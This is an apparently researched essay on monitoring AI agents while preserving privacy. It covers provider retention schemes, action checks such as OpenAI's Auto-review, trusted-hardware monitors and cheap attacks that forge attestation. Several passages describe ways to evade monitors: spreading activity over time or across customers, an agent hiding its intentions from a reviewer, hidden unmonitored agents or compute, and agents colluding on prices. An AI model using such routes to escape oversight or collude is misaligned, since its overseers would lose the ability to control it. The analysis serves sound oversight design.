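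This sequence may have a gap near the start. The system is supposed to catch requests that look innocent separately, but it stores an innocent-looking request only if the initial check refers it or the sample includes it. If the system never stored the thief's first conversation, the software can't connect it with the second. The gap shrinks as the initial check refers more requests and as the sample grows.

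Enterprise Frontier Safeguards seems to keep a fuller record. The manufacturer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own keys, access rules and audit log. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or evidence of stolen credentials. Amazon and Google operate the safeguards for the versions of Claude they run themselves, so that data never leaves their clouds.

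When the software links the thief's conversations, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The manufacturer's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up. According to Anthropic's announcement, the alert goes directly to the customer, whose staff decide what it means. The announcement describes no matching signal to Anthropic and no appeal procedure.

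The length of the rolling window is undisclosed. Help Net Security notes that this matters to anyone working out what an attacker could hide by spreading activity out over time, and that Anthropic has never argued that detection requires 30 days in particular.

Both designs keep the provider's employees away from the text, but the provider's own software still has to decrypt and read the records to find a pattern in them, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in September for not explaining how this would work or publishing an independent audit. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but hard to verify. One possible remedy is attestation, in which hardware issues a signed report of the software loaded on it.

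OpenAI's promise to avoid human review also has exceptions. After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for that customer. One alternative, Private Retention, stores encrypted records on OpenAI's own infrastructure but still rules out human review unless the law requires it. The other, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI employees read conversations that its classifiers flag, and applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore apply something close to Anthropic's June rule to customers it is worried about.

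### Comparison with Apple's scanner

Apple's abandoned photo scanner also checked content at the endpoint and sent out limited signals, but it differs from monitoring AI agents this way on most of the points people argued about in 2021.

| | Apple's photo scanner | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The owner's phone, with the final steps on Apple's servers | Records in the customer's cloud storage | Records in the customer's cloud storage |
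| Target | Copies of known abuse images | Patterns of misuse across related interactions | Signs of serious misuse, including cyber and biological threats and stolen credentials |
| Recipient of alerts | Apple, then a child-protection body that works with the police | The customer in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity | The customer's security team |
| Consent | The owner could turn off iCloud Photos | A company applies for the service and sets up the storage | A company opts in, or accepts retention by Anthropic |

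The location of the monitoring favours the AI companies over Apple. Apple would have put a scanner on people's own devices. An AI provider's computers have to process a prompt to answer it, so a monitor that reads the prompt there does not give the provider access to a space that was previously closed to it.

The new intrusion is that the customer now stores up to a month of conversations, which an intruder might steal or a court might demand. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made OpenAI keep conversations that it would otherwise have erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. By early September, neither provider had addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs held on a customer's servers.

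Apple's design was more restrained in what it looked for. Its software searched only for pictures on a list, whereas the AI companies' monitors have to judge a series of conversations as a whole, and they read innocent records in full to do it. As of early September, neither AI company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe.

The recipient matters most in the stolen-key example, where the alert goes to the victim, who wants it and can act on it, whereas Apple's phone would have reported on its owner. Levy and Robinson had made a similar case for the grooming detector on a child's phone. Large companies have also long monitored their own staff for insider threats, and Anthropic says customers asked for help extending this to agents.

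Consent is harder to compare. A bank can negotiate, and several banks did, whereas an iPhone owner could only accept or reject Apple's terms. But the bank consents on behalf of the employees who write the prompts and the clients whose files the agent reads, none of whom signed anything. The company's own choice is also limited, because if it rejects both retention by Anthropic and the new safeguards, it can use only older Claude models unless it qualifies for the temporary exemption.

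### Personal devices and open-weight models

Neither system covers private individuals. OpenAI's excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic retains consumer conversations anyway. When a person uses an agent that runs on the provider's servers, the provider already has the text and does not need a monitor on the user's side.

A user might still want a monitor on their own laptop for protection against the provider. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI services. The bait led Dragos to three providers that intruders had breached, and somebody tried stolen keys to Amazon's cloud within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention is a promise and cannot by itself prevent a leak, so software on the laptop should stop secrets before a prompt leaves. McDaniel works for GitGuardian,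 whose business is detecting leaked secrets, so the remedy should be treated with some caution, although Dragos ran the experiment itself.

Such a check is easy to justify because it serves the user, but it doesn't protect other people the user's agent might harm. To protect them, a monitor has to watch what the agent says and does, and report it even when the user would rather it didn't.

The question of who should run the monitor becomes pressing with open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what people do with them. Who could run it depends on who controls each part of the system. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model is in the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic, and could check records in its customers' storage in the same way. Amazon and Google already operate Anthropic's safeguards on their own platforms, so a model's developer does not have to run the check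 itself.

An employer could install a monitor on the computers it issues to watch the agents its staff run on them, just as employers already install security software. The maker of the harness around the model could also build in a check. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on personal agents act. A harness for open-weight models could include such a check too.

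On a privately owned machine, though, the owner can remove the monitor or use a different harness. Anthropic and OpenAI can make monitoring a condition of access because they can refuse requests, but no provider can refuse requests to a model whose weights are on the owner's disk. A monitor in the operating system would be harder to remove, but it would read people's private work on their own computers and report it to someone else. This would be nearly the same as the original form of client-side scanning, except that the software would interpret text instead of checking pictures against a list. For individuals running open-weight models, monitoring at the endpoint is therefore either voluntary or very intrusive.

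### When the customer is the wrongdoer

The case is harder than that of the stolen key when the manufacturer's own managers direct the agent to break into the supplier's systems and read its price list. The manufacturer is then the culprit, and it controls both the storage that holds the evidence and the keys that protect it.

Under Anthropic's system, the Safety Case goes to the manufacturer's security team. An honest employee there might raise the alarm, but may work for the managers who gave the order. If the team does nothing, people outside the company may never see the alert.

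OpenAI would at least learn that a severe alert of a certain type had occurred, and it could cut the manufacturer off. But it could not tell from the category and severity whether the manufacturer was attacking a supplier or running an authorised test of its own defences, since both can involve much the same requests. OpenAI would have to ask the manufacturer for its records. An honest company could regain access by showing them, but a dishonest one could withhold some or all of them. Gogia describes the customer as holding the case and the vendor as holding the alert, and adds that the work of gathering evidence has moved to the customer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges that such systems still face.

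A dishonest customer might also destroy the records. OpenAI's 30-day requirement forbids early deletion, and its index could show that a record was missing. A missing record would be good grounds for suspicion, and perhaps for closing the account, but the text would still be lost.

Supporters answer that the checks that read each request as it arrives still apply, so a customer cannot simply ask for help with an obvious attack. They add that both companies decide who is eligible, and that a bank that has spent months negotiating terms is unlikely to be a front for criminals. OpenAI can also move a suspicious customer to Safety Retention, which allows its employees to read flagged conversations. But it has to notify the customer in advance, so a guilty one would have time to stop or go elsewhere.

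None of this helps much against an attacker who works through several customers at once, say with keys stolen from five different companies. Each company's records may contain too little to trigger an alert, and a monitor that reads only one company's storage at a time would never connect them. Anthropic's June rule made everyone's conversations accessible to one provider's systems, which could in principle compare them, and it let an approved reviewer from outside the customer's company read what those systems flagged. This outside access made the rule better suited to catching a dishonest customer, but it was also why honest customers objected.

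## The case for leaving private channels uninspected and checking actions

Defenders of private channels would not let outsiders inspect an agent's messages at all. They argue that a channel with a built-in inspector is no longer private, however little the inspector reports. They would instead limit harm at the point where the agent acts on the world, such as when it makes a payment, places an order, deletes something or asks for access to another system.

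Cryptographers and privacy lawyers object to inspecting private channels, mainly in writing about phones and messaging apps. The checks on actions come from engineers who worry about stolen data and deleted files. Neither group set out to write a policy for agents whose messages are hidden, so applying their work to these agents takes some inference.

### An assistant that could answer to someone else

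Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in January 2025 that AI assistants could undo much of what encrypted messaging had achieved. Companies had been able to encrypt so much data over the previous decade because their servers never needed to process it. An assistant that summarises or answers messages has to process them, and most phones were too weak to run a powerful model, so the private text would go to a server. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects a message only until delivery. One member of a group chat could turn on such an assistant and send everybody's messages to the company that runs it.

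Green worried more about whom the assistant would serve. British and European lawmakers wanted software that could find new abuse images and grooming in private messages, and some British proposals extended to hate speech and fraud. This requires AI that can understand conversations, which is hard to build while keeping them private, and companies had resisted building it. But a general-purpose agent would have this ability anyway, because its owner wants it to read mail, order food and negotiate with lenders. A government could then demand to ask the agent its own questions, such as whether the owner might be cheating on taxes. Officials might even say that this protected privacy, since no police officer would go through anyone's papers.

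On this argument, who may question the model matters much more than whether it runs on the phone or on protected hardware in a data centre. Green was not confident that society would make the right choice about who may question it, which is a political forecast. The European talks have so far gone somewhat better than he feared, since the negotiators provisionally left encrypted content out, but they did not test what governments will ask for once most people have a capable agent.

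Green's argument about assistants on people's phones also applies to monitors, because a monitor that can interpret any conversation can be redirected to look for something else with just a new instruction. Green did not propose a scheme for overseeing agents.

### What counts as private

Green was commenting on *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), in which nine researchers at New York University and Cornell asked whether an AI model can process encrypted messages without breaking the guarantee of end-to-end encryption. Under their strict definition of that guarantee, nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message's content, including anything derived from it, such as its first letter or whether it contains a certain word.

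They make four recommendations:

1. Nobody should use end-to-end encrypted content to train AI models that other people share. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, explain that models often memorise training data, which other users may then extract.
2. AI features should process messages on the user's own device whenever possible. If the processing happens elsewhere, no third party may see or use the content, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests.
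3. A messaging company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content.
4. AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on. Meaningful consent is complicated because a conversation has several participants, and Knodel and Fábrega advise people to make sure their contacts aren't inviting bots into it.

These recommendations concern features such as summaries and suggested replies, and would be very demanding for monitors. OpenAI's system for zero-retention customers sends the company only an alert's category and severity, but both derive from the content. If the content came from an end-to-end encrypted conversation, sending even that much would breach confidentiality as Knodel and colleagues define it. A monitor that reports to outsiders would also break the rule about fulfilling the user's requests, unless the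 user had asked for it.

A definition can't settle whether such a small disclosure is worth the harm it might prevent. But Knodel and colleagues have a practical reason to be strict. Journalists and dissidents are safer when billions of people use the same encryption, because using it doesn't single them out. If companies keep giving it up for convenience, people can no longer assume that an encrypted app is private. This reason is weaker for two companies negotiating over bearings than for a personal agent that reads its owner's messages.

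### Encrypted messages between agents

Who counts as a third party is less obvious when agents communicate. Suppose the manufacturer's and the supplier's agents negotiate over an end-to-end encrypted channel, and each company's harness holds its own secret key. If both models run on their owners' servers, only the two companies can read the negotiation.

If the manufacturer's model runs in a provider's cloud, the provider's computers also process the supplier's decrypted replies, which the supplier may never have agreed to. The strict standard requires that the provider be unable to see or use the text, and Knodel and Fábrega judge that no practical technology yet achieves this for large models. A conversation between two cloud-based agents can therefore be less private than their owners suppose, even when the channel is properly encrypted.

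The manufacturer can run its own monitor on its agent's messages without sharing the alerts with outsiders, so defenders of private channels can accept much endpoint monitoring. They object when software that someone else controls reads the messages, or when reports go to anyone the participants didn't choose.

### Controls that don't need the conversation

An outsider who cannot read the negotiation can still limit in several ways what the purchasing agent does, and the manufacturer can set most of these limits before the first message.

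Checking actions starts with narrow permissions. The agent's account might be able to look up delivery records, write to approved suppliers and place one order of up to $42,000, but not open the payroll or change a supplier's bank details. For agents that companies build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends giving each agent only the access it needs. If an agent has its own account, the guide recommends using one set up for software rather than an employee's personal account. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) explains that, for agents that use tools on their own, excessive permissions, weak isolation and instructions planted by outsiders make one another worse. If a supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll, an agent that cannot open the payroll cannot carry it out.

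The harness lets the agent read and draft freely but pauses for approval before any consequential action, such as committing money. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something in a connected app require human approval by default, though whoever sets up the agent can relax this.

The harness also logs each tool call with its time, tool, result and the name of anyone who approved it. Sending a message is also a tool call, so a complete log would contain the whole conversation. To keep the channel private, the log has to record only each message's recipient, time and perhaps length.

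Identity lets other people connect an action with the agent behind it. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request it sends. The signature is more reliable than the label that programs send to identify themselves, because the agent's label can look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. A similar signature could let the supplier verify that an order came from the manufacturer's agent. It wouldn't show that the order was wise or honest. An agent built for crime could leave the signature off, but suppliers could refuse unsigned orders.

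The messaging company can supply traffic metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when and how much, because the guarantee that Knodel and colleagues describe covers only content. If the metadata, a strange payment or a victim's complaint raises suspicion, investigators can ask a court to order the companies at the endpoints to hand over their transcripts. They then read one conversation for a stated reason, so they have to choose their targets, as Abelson and colleagues valued in the wiretap warrant. This works only if somebody kept the transcript.

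### OpenAI's checks before an agent acts

In September 2026 OpenAI released dots, always-on personal agents that run a separate check before they act. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. While its owner is busy elsewhere, it looks for ways to help by reading those apps with tools that cannot change anything. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Owners can also set rules on what a dot may do on its own.

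OpenAI has published figures for Auto-review, a check of this type in its coding agent Codex. It also uses Auto-review to secure the persistent agents it runs internally. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. Previously the user had to give that approval. With Auto-review, a second agent approves or refuses each request based on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. It gives a reason for each refusal so that Codex can look for a safer way, and repeated refusals end the run.

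Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. Auto-review examined the other 720, each of which would have interrupted a person under the old arrangement, and refused seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

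Those interruptions had been a security problem because tired users approved commands they didn't understand, or turned the restrictions off. A sizable minority had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which allows almost anything. If the manufacturer's staff had to approve every purchase, they too could soon stop reading the requests.

The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. It refused 90.3 percent of artificial test cases where an agent went too far, for instance by transferring data or weakening security without permission, and 99.3 percent of planted instructions to run hostile code or send out secrets. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and that an agent hiding its intentions might make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. They recommend using other monitoring alongside it, including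 of the chain of thought.

Auto-review also shows how hard it is to judge an action without reading anything. Deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, and the reviewer can't tell which without knowing the user's instructions. Green's worry therefore also applies to Auto-review, because a model that reads instructions and judges intent could be told to judge other things. A fixed spending limit can't be repurposed this way, but it also can't distinguish a sensible exception from theft. An agent's owner might rely on fixed limits for payments and access, and have the reviewer report only to them.

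### Back to the bearings

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to send a $42,000 deposit to a bank account that the supplier has never used. A check can compare the account with the supplier's record and stop the payment, whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed a planted instruction or had a plan of its own. Unlike most other controls, this check works equally well if the agent reasons in activations or exchanges them with the supplier's agent, because the payment system still needs a readable amount and account number.

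A leak is much harder to stop. The agent has permission to write to the supplier, so a message that discloses the rival's $3.90 quote looks like any other message in the log. The manufacturer could withhold the quote from the agent, but then the agent would negotiate without knowing what another supplier would charge for the bearings. Otherwise the manufacturer has to read the outgoing messages. It is entitled to do so, but outsiders such as the rival whose quote is secret cannot check that it does.

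Price-fixing is worse, because the principals may be involved. Three suppliers' agents might agree over an encrypted channel never to quote below $4.10. The manufacturer would then receive offers of, say, $4.10, $4.14 and $4.18. Each offer would be lawful by itself, and each supplier's action check would find that its agent stayed within its price range. American and European competition law generally requires proof that the firms coordinated, and similar prices alone don't prove it. Metadata could help, since rival sellers' agents have little reason to exchange messages just before every tender. It might justify an order for the transcripts. If the suppliers had deleted them, or if their agents had exchanged only activations, the authorities would have to build a case from prices, testimony and any other evidence they could find.

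Some harms consist of many small acts. An agent that needs approval for orders above $5,000 could split its $42,000 purchase into nine smaller ones. A limit on total spending would easily catch that. But suppose that purchasing agents at a hundred manufacturers each reserve a few more bearings than they need, in case of a shortage, and together cause one. No agent exceeds its permissions, and no single company's log shows anything wrong. Reading the agents' messages might not help much either, since they may not have discussed it.

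### What the logs give away

Critics reply that metadata and action logs can expose people almost as badly as their messages. A personal agent's log might show that it searched for cancer clinics, booked an appointment on Tuesday, cancelled a meeting and moved money out of savings. Anyone who saw the log could work out what had happened without reading a message. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the related concern that agents will generate new datasets about their users and store them where the users cannot reach them.

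The law may also treat such records as less sensitive than they are. In 2021 the Indian government introduced rules requiring messaging platforms to identify the first person to share a piece of content. Knodel and colleagues note that this doesn't violate the confidentiality of end-to-end encryption, because the sender's identity isn't part of the message. But it could still put a dissident at risk by letting the police trace them.

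The reply is correct about the danger, but it doesn't show that reading the content would be better. A monitor that reads an agent's full transcript usually learns about its actions too, so withholding the conversation still reduces what the monitor learns. The benefit is smaller for agents than for people who only chat, because agents do much of their work through tools. Levy and Robinson's complaint that metadata rarely gives the police enough to act on is compatible with all this, because a list of contacts and appointments can reveal a good deal about an innocent person's life without proving that anyone committed a crime.

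Owners can limit the damage by keeping the log themselves, recording only actions that cross a boundary, and deleting entries after a fixed period. Defaults chosen for convenience may make this harder. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex by default keeps transcripts of Auto-review's sessions on the user's machine, partly so that users can study past requests before adjusting permissions.

Short, sparse logs are enough to stop an unauthorised payment, because the check happens before the money moves. They are much less useful against price-fixing or the bearings shortage, where investigators may need months of records from several companies. Whoever held those pooled records could see in detail what each manufacturer was buying, from whom and at what price, which is the kind of information the companies encrypted their negotiations to protect.

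## The case for running the monitor inside trusted hardware

The bearing companies' pooled records would be much less dangerous if a program could search them for price-fixing but no person could read them. Trusted hardware might allow this. A monitor sealed inside a chip's trusted execution environment could read all the records and release only a narrow alert, and outsiders could check which program was reading them.

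If that works, more oversight need not mean an equal loss of privacy. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) suggests that we may not have to choose between the two. She wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to restrict dangerous AI development, and her main interest is how countries could verify such a treaty. She worries that governments will excuse mass surveillance as a "freedom tax" necessary for safety. She proposes instead setting rules for how the software handles data. Every request would have to pass through safety filters, and anything they flagged would go to a second sealed AI system, which would decide what to do.

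Tetali of OpenAI made a similar case in a 2026 talk at a conference of USENIX, a computing association. Tetali argued that encryption and attested hardware can improve both safety and privacy, although people often assume that safety requires broad access to users' data and that privacy means giving up safeguards. Tetali also argued that these technologies offer stronger guarantees than a company's policy because outsiders can audit them.

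A sealed monitor could also help someone who has no access to the conversation, such as the rival that quoted $3.90 for the bearings. The monitor could alert the rival if the manufacturer's agent disclosed the quote, without revealing anything else about the negotiation.

### What the chip does differently

Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. Normally the hypervisor can read all of their memory. In a trusted execution environment, the chip encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory but can read only encrypted data. Intel sells this protection as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. An older Intel version, SGX, initially offered little memory and needed specially written programs, whereas the newer systems can run ordinary software.

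The chip also provides attestation, its signed report on the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why this is useful for AI, where three parties may distrust one another. The model's owner wants to protect its weights, the customer wants to protect its text, and the cloud company wants to assure both that it can't see the weights or the text. The computation needs both decrypted, so they have to be decrypted somewhere none of the three parties can look.

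Trusted hardware is harder to use for large models because they run mostly on AI chips separate from the main processor. Nvidia's H100 has its own protected mode, produces its own signed report, and can exchange encrypted data with the main processor. But the largest models need many such chips, and each connection between them needs protection too.

### An attested session, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer's agent runs on a sealed machine in the cloud, next to a monitor that compares the agent's outgoing messages with the rival's quote. The steps below follow the usual design for private AI services and add the rival's alert.

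1. The machine measures its software as it starts. It computes a hash of each component before running it and combines that with a running total: new total = H(old total, component's hash). Changing, removing or reordering a component gives a different final value, so this value, called the measurement, identifies what the machine loaded. It doesn't cover settings that the designers left out of the calculation, or changes that an intruder makes later.

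2. The chip signs a report. The manufacturer's software sends a random number, and the chip returns it with the measurement and the firmware versions, all signed with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The random number proves that the report is new. The signature proves that a real chip recorded the measurement, provided nobody has stolen or forged a key. The report doesn't establish where the chip is or who can physically reach it.

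3. The manufacturer and the rival look for the measurement in a public log of released versions. A match shows that they are dealing with a published version and not a special copy made to spy on them. It doesn't show that the published monitor is acceptable, which is a separate question. Nor does it show that the program came from the published source code, unless auditors can compile that code themselves and get an identical program.

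4. The AI company's key server checks the report and releases the key that decrypts the model. The manufacturer's software and the rival's each open an encrypted channel into the sealed machine and send the prompt and the quote. If the machine accepted data before these checks, it would hold the data for a while with nobody having confirmed what it was running. Even with the right order, this step protects the text only if the channel ends in the same machine that produced the report.

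5. The model and the monitor run together. The cloud company can see how much data passes and when, but not the content. The software sends every outgoing message through the monitor because the auditors approved a version with no other exit. The hardware would not stop a badly designed program from sending the text elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an agent in a sealed machine at Amazon but has it query Claude over the internet. The prompts then leave the sealed machine, and Anthropic can read them.

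6. The alert leaves. The rival needs only a yes or no, which is one bit of information. A general monitor with eight categories of alert and four levels of severity could send 33 different reports, including "no alert", so each would reveal at most about five bits (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04). It should send them at fixed times, since the timing could reveal more. None of this guarantees delivery, because the cloud company still controls the power and the network. The software could hold each message to the supplier until the rival's computer acknowledged the monitor's report, but then the rival could stall the negotiation.

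Even the one-bit alert would breach end-to-end encryption under Knodel and colleagues' strict definition. The manufacturer might accept that to get better quotes. The supplier would have to agree too, because its replies also pass through the monitor.

Running the monitor inside trusted hardware gives it access to the agents' messages but doesn't make them easier to understand. If two agents exchange activations, the monitor still has to work out what the activations mean.

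### Private AI clouds in use

Several companies already run AI services on this pattern. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. In 2025, Meta introduced Private Processing, which lets its AI summarise WhatsApp messages, and Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own AI chips. All three are meant to let the user's device check what a server is running before sending it anything private.

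To guard against tampering, Apple also takes X-ray and optical scans of circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and inspects a sample of the boards again after installation. Requests travel through other companies' relays, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it.

Meta's system comes closest to a sealed monitor. A second model, in its own trusted execution environment, checks whether the AI's message summaries meet Meta's standards. This shows the idea can work in a mass-market product, though checking a short summary is much easier than monitoring an agent across hundreds of tool calls.

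OpenAI said in late 2025 that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT conversations so that even OpenAI could not read them, and to look for safety problems with automated systems. A small team of vetted reviewers might still see cases of serious misuse. This would allow more human access than Private Safety Processing normally does.

Before Meta launched its service, the security firm Trail of Bits audited the design and found that its measurements could omit important settings. According to Gloria Z, these included feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off, and the options an operator supplies at startup. If a monitor had a "skip checks" setting and the measurement covered the program but not the setting, the report would look the same whether or not the monitor was working. She considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an adversary doesn't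 have to break any cryptography. The startup Tinfoil addresses the problem by including a configuration file in the measurement and having the first program that runs enforce it.

Trail of Bits also found that Meta's attestation reports lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker could have reused an old report indefinitely. Meta fixed that. Another problem was harder to fix: outsiders could not reproduce Meta's exact program by compiling its source code, and Trail of Bits warned that changing a single instruction might be enough to add a back door. At the end of 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully solved this, and Google had not published the source code.

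Gloria Z hopes that governments can build on these products, since customers already pay companies to make them verifiable. An auditor could request the same signed report that a user's phone requests. But she concedes that companies gain little from making their systems robust against extreme adversaries such as governments, and may neglect updates or skip tedious checks.

### Attacks on the chips

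Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four cheap attacks on trusted hardware, all of which require physical access to the server. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* summarises WireTap's cost and results. The same group extended their work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent attack.

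| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory on older Intel servers |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the key that signs SGX reports on older Intel servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the keys that sign reports on current, fully updated Intel servers, and of data on AMD servers |
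| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Assurance that memory is up to date on Intel and AMD servers, and truthful measurements on Intel TDX |

Earlier research had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000, so people who relied on these chips could assume that few attackers would try. Prices this low undermine that assumption. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is also the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

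Forged reports are worse than leaks for a sealed monitor, because a leak exposes the customer's text, while a forgery also gives the overseer false confidence. The owner of a machine could use a stolen signing key to run an unmonitored agent and present a valid report that the monitor was there. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated something close to this when they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work with no protection.

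The chipmakers reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that an update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors, so the TEE.fail attack should keep working as long as those processors are in use. The DDRop researchers reported their results to both companies before publishing.

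The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a server behind guards and locked doors, but some people want more from trusted hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that recommends using confidential computing to protect the weights of the most dangerous models, provided the hardware resists physical attacks.

Who has physical access depends on where the agent runs. If the manufacturer rents a machine from a cloud company, its managers can't walk into the data centre, and the cloud company has little reason to risk its reputation by helping them cheat. If the manufacturer runs the agent on its own server, its managers can tamper with the chip for as long as they like. Chipmakers developed this technology to protect a customer from the machine's operator, but here the monitor is supposed to constrain the operator, against whom the signed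 report is weakest.

An overseer could require agents to run in a reputable data centre, but the chip's report doesn't prove that they do. The *Physical integrity* post, written by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on these chips, compares the three largest cloud companies. The engineer could run Google's published startup software in a basement and get a report that looked as if it came from Google's data centre. Microsoft adds a signature showing that a machine is in its cloud, but outsiders can't match the software in that signature chain to its source code. Amazon's Nitro system gives a simple signed statement, but customers have to trust Amazon completely to rely on it. Intel has designed a way for data centre operators to vouch for particular processors, though the tools had not shipped when the post appeared.

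Governments can also compel the people who run the hardware. According to the post, American authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Its author speculates that a government might defeat the protection without touching the machine, by obtaining a chip's root keys from the manufacturer and the encrypted traffic from the cloud company. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and describes its purpose more modestly as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

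Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) reports that a malicious cloud operator could use software alone to forge valid reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software could extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines.

Another flaw is in the connection, not the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found a user's software could check a genuine sealed machine and then, without warning, encrypt its data for a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. The Internet's standards body is now developing a better protocol using formal verification (mathematical checks of the protocol's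 design).

Using several machines would help prevent forgeries but not leaks. Suppose an Intel server at one company and an AMD server at another both have to check the negotiation. Someone trying to suppress an alert would have to compromise both servers, but someone trying to steal the text would only have to compromise the easier one.

Gloria Z thinks most of these weaknesses are fixable and worries more about who makes the keys. A small number of chipmakers certify them, and anyone who obtained a chipmaker's certifying key could produce valid reports without owning a chip. Countries that signed an AI treaty would probably not rely on chipmakers from a single country. Projects such as OpenTitan should help by publishing security chip designs that anyone can inspect, but buyers would still have to trust the factory that makes the chips.

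### One sealed machine among many

Even perfect chips would leave a large gap, because attestation covers only one deployment and the hypervisor can start another virtual machine beside it. The manufacturer could give the rival a clean report for its monitored agent while a second, unmonitored agent disclosed the quote to the supplier. The monitor could not detect this, because sealed machines cannot inspect each other.

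Gloria Z illustrates the gap with a data centre of 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The owner presents valid reports for 99 percent of its capacity and secretly uses the rest to train a model. MIRI's proposed treaty sets a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, and the time to reach it follows from simple division:

- Hidden capacity: 0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second
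- Time needed: 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

She rounds this to about 100 days, assuming the chips run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the owner would need about 290 days. To keep an owner below the threshold for ten years of full-speed operation, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.03 percent of the capacity, or three chips out of 10,000.

Hidden agents are even harder to rule out, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A manufacturer might need only a single server, or an account with another AI provider, to run an unmonitored purchasing agent. Inspectors could account for 99 percent of a data centre and still know very little about whether such an agent existed.

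Several partial remedies exist. Training and ordinary use of a model draw power and send data in different patterns, so meters on the building could expose some false declarations. An inspector could also make a chip run a quick calculation, without warning, using the model it is supposed to hold in memory. If the owner had loaded a different model, the answer would come late.

Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the work the owner has declared. If 300 declarations are false and inspectors check 1 percent of all declarations at random, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But work the owner never declared can't appear in the sample. Gloria Z lists finding undeclared computing among the problems with no settled design, and warns that very detailed measurements of a chip's activity can reveal secrets from sealed programs.

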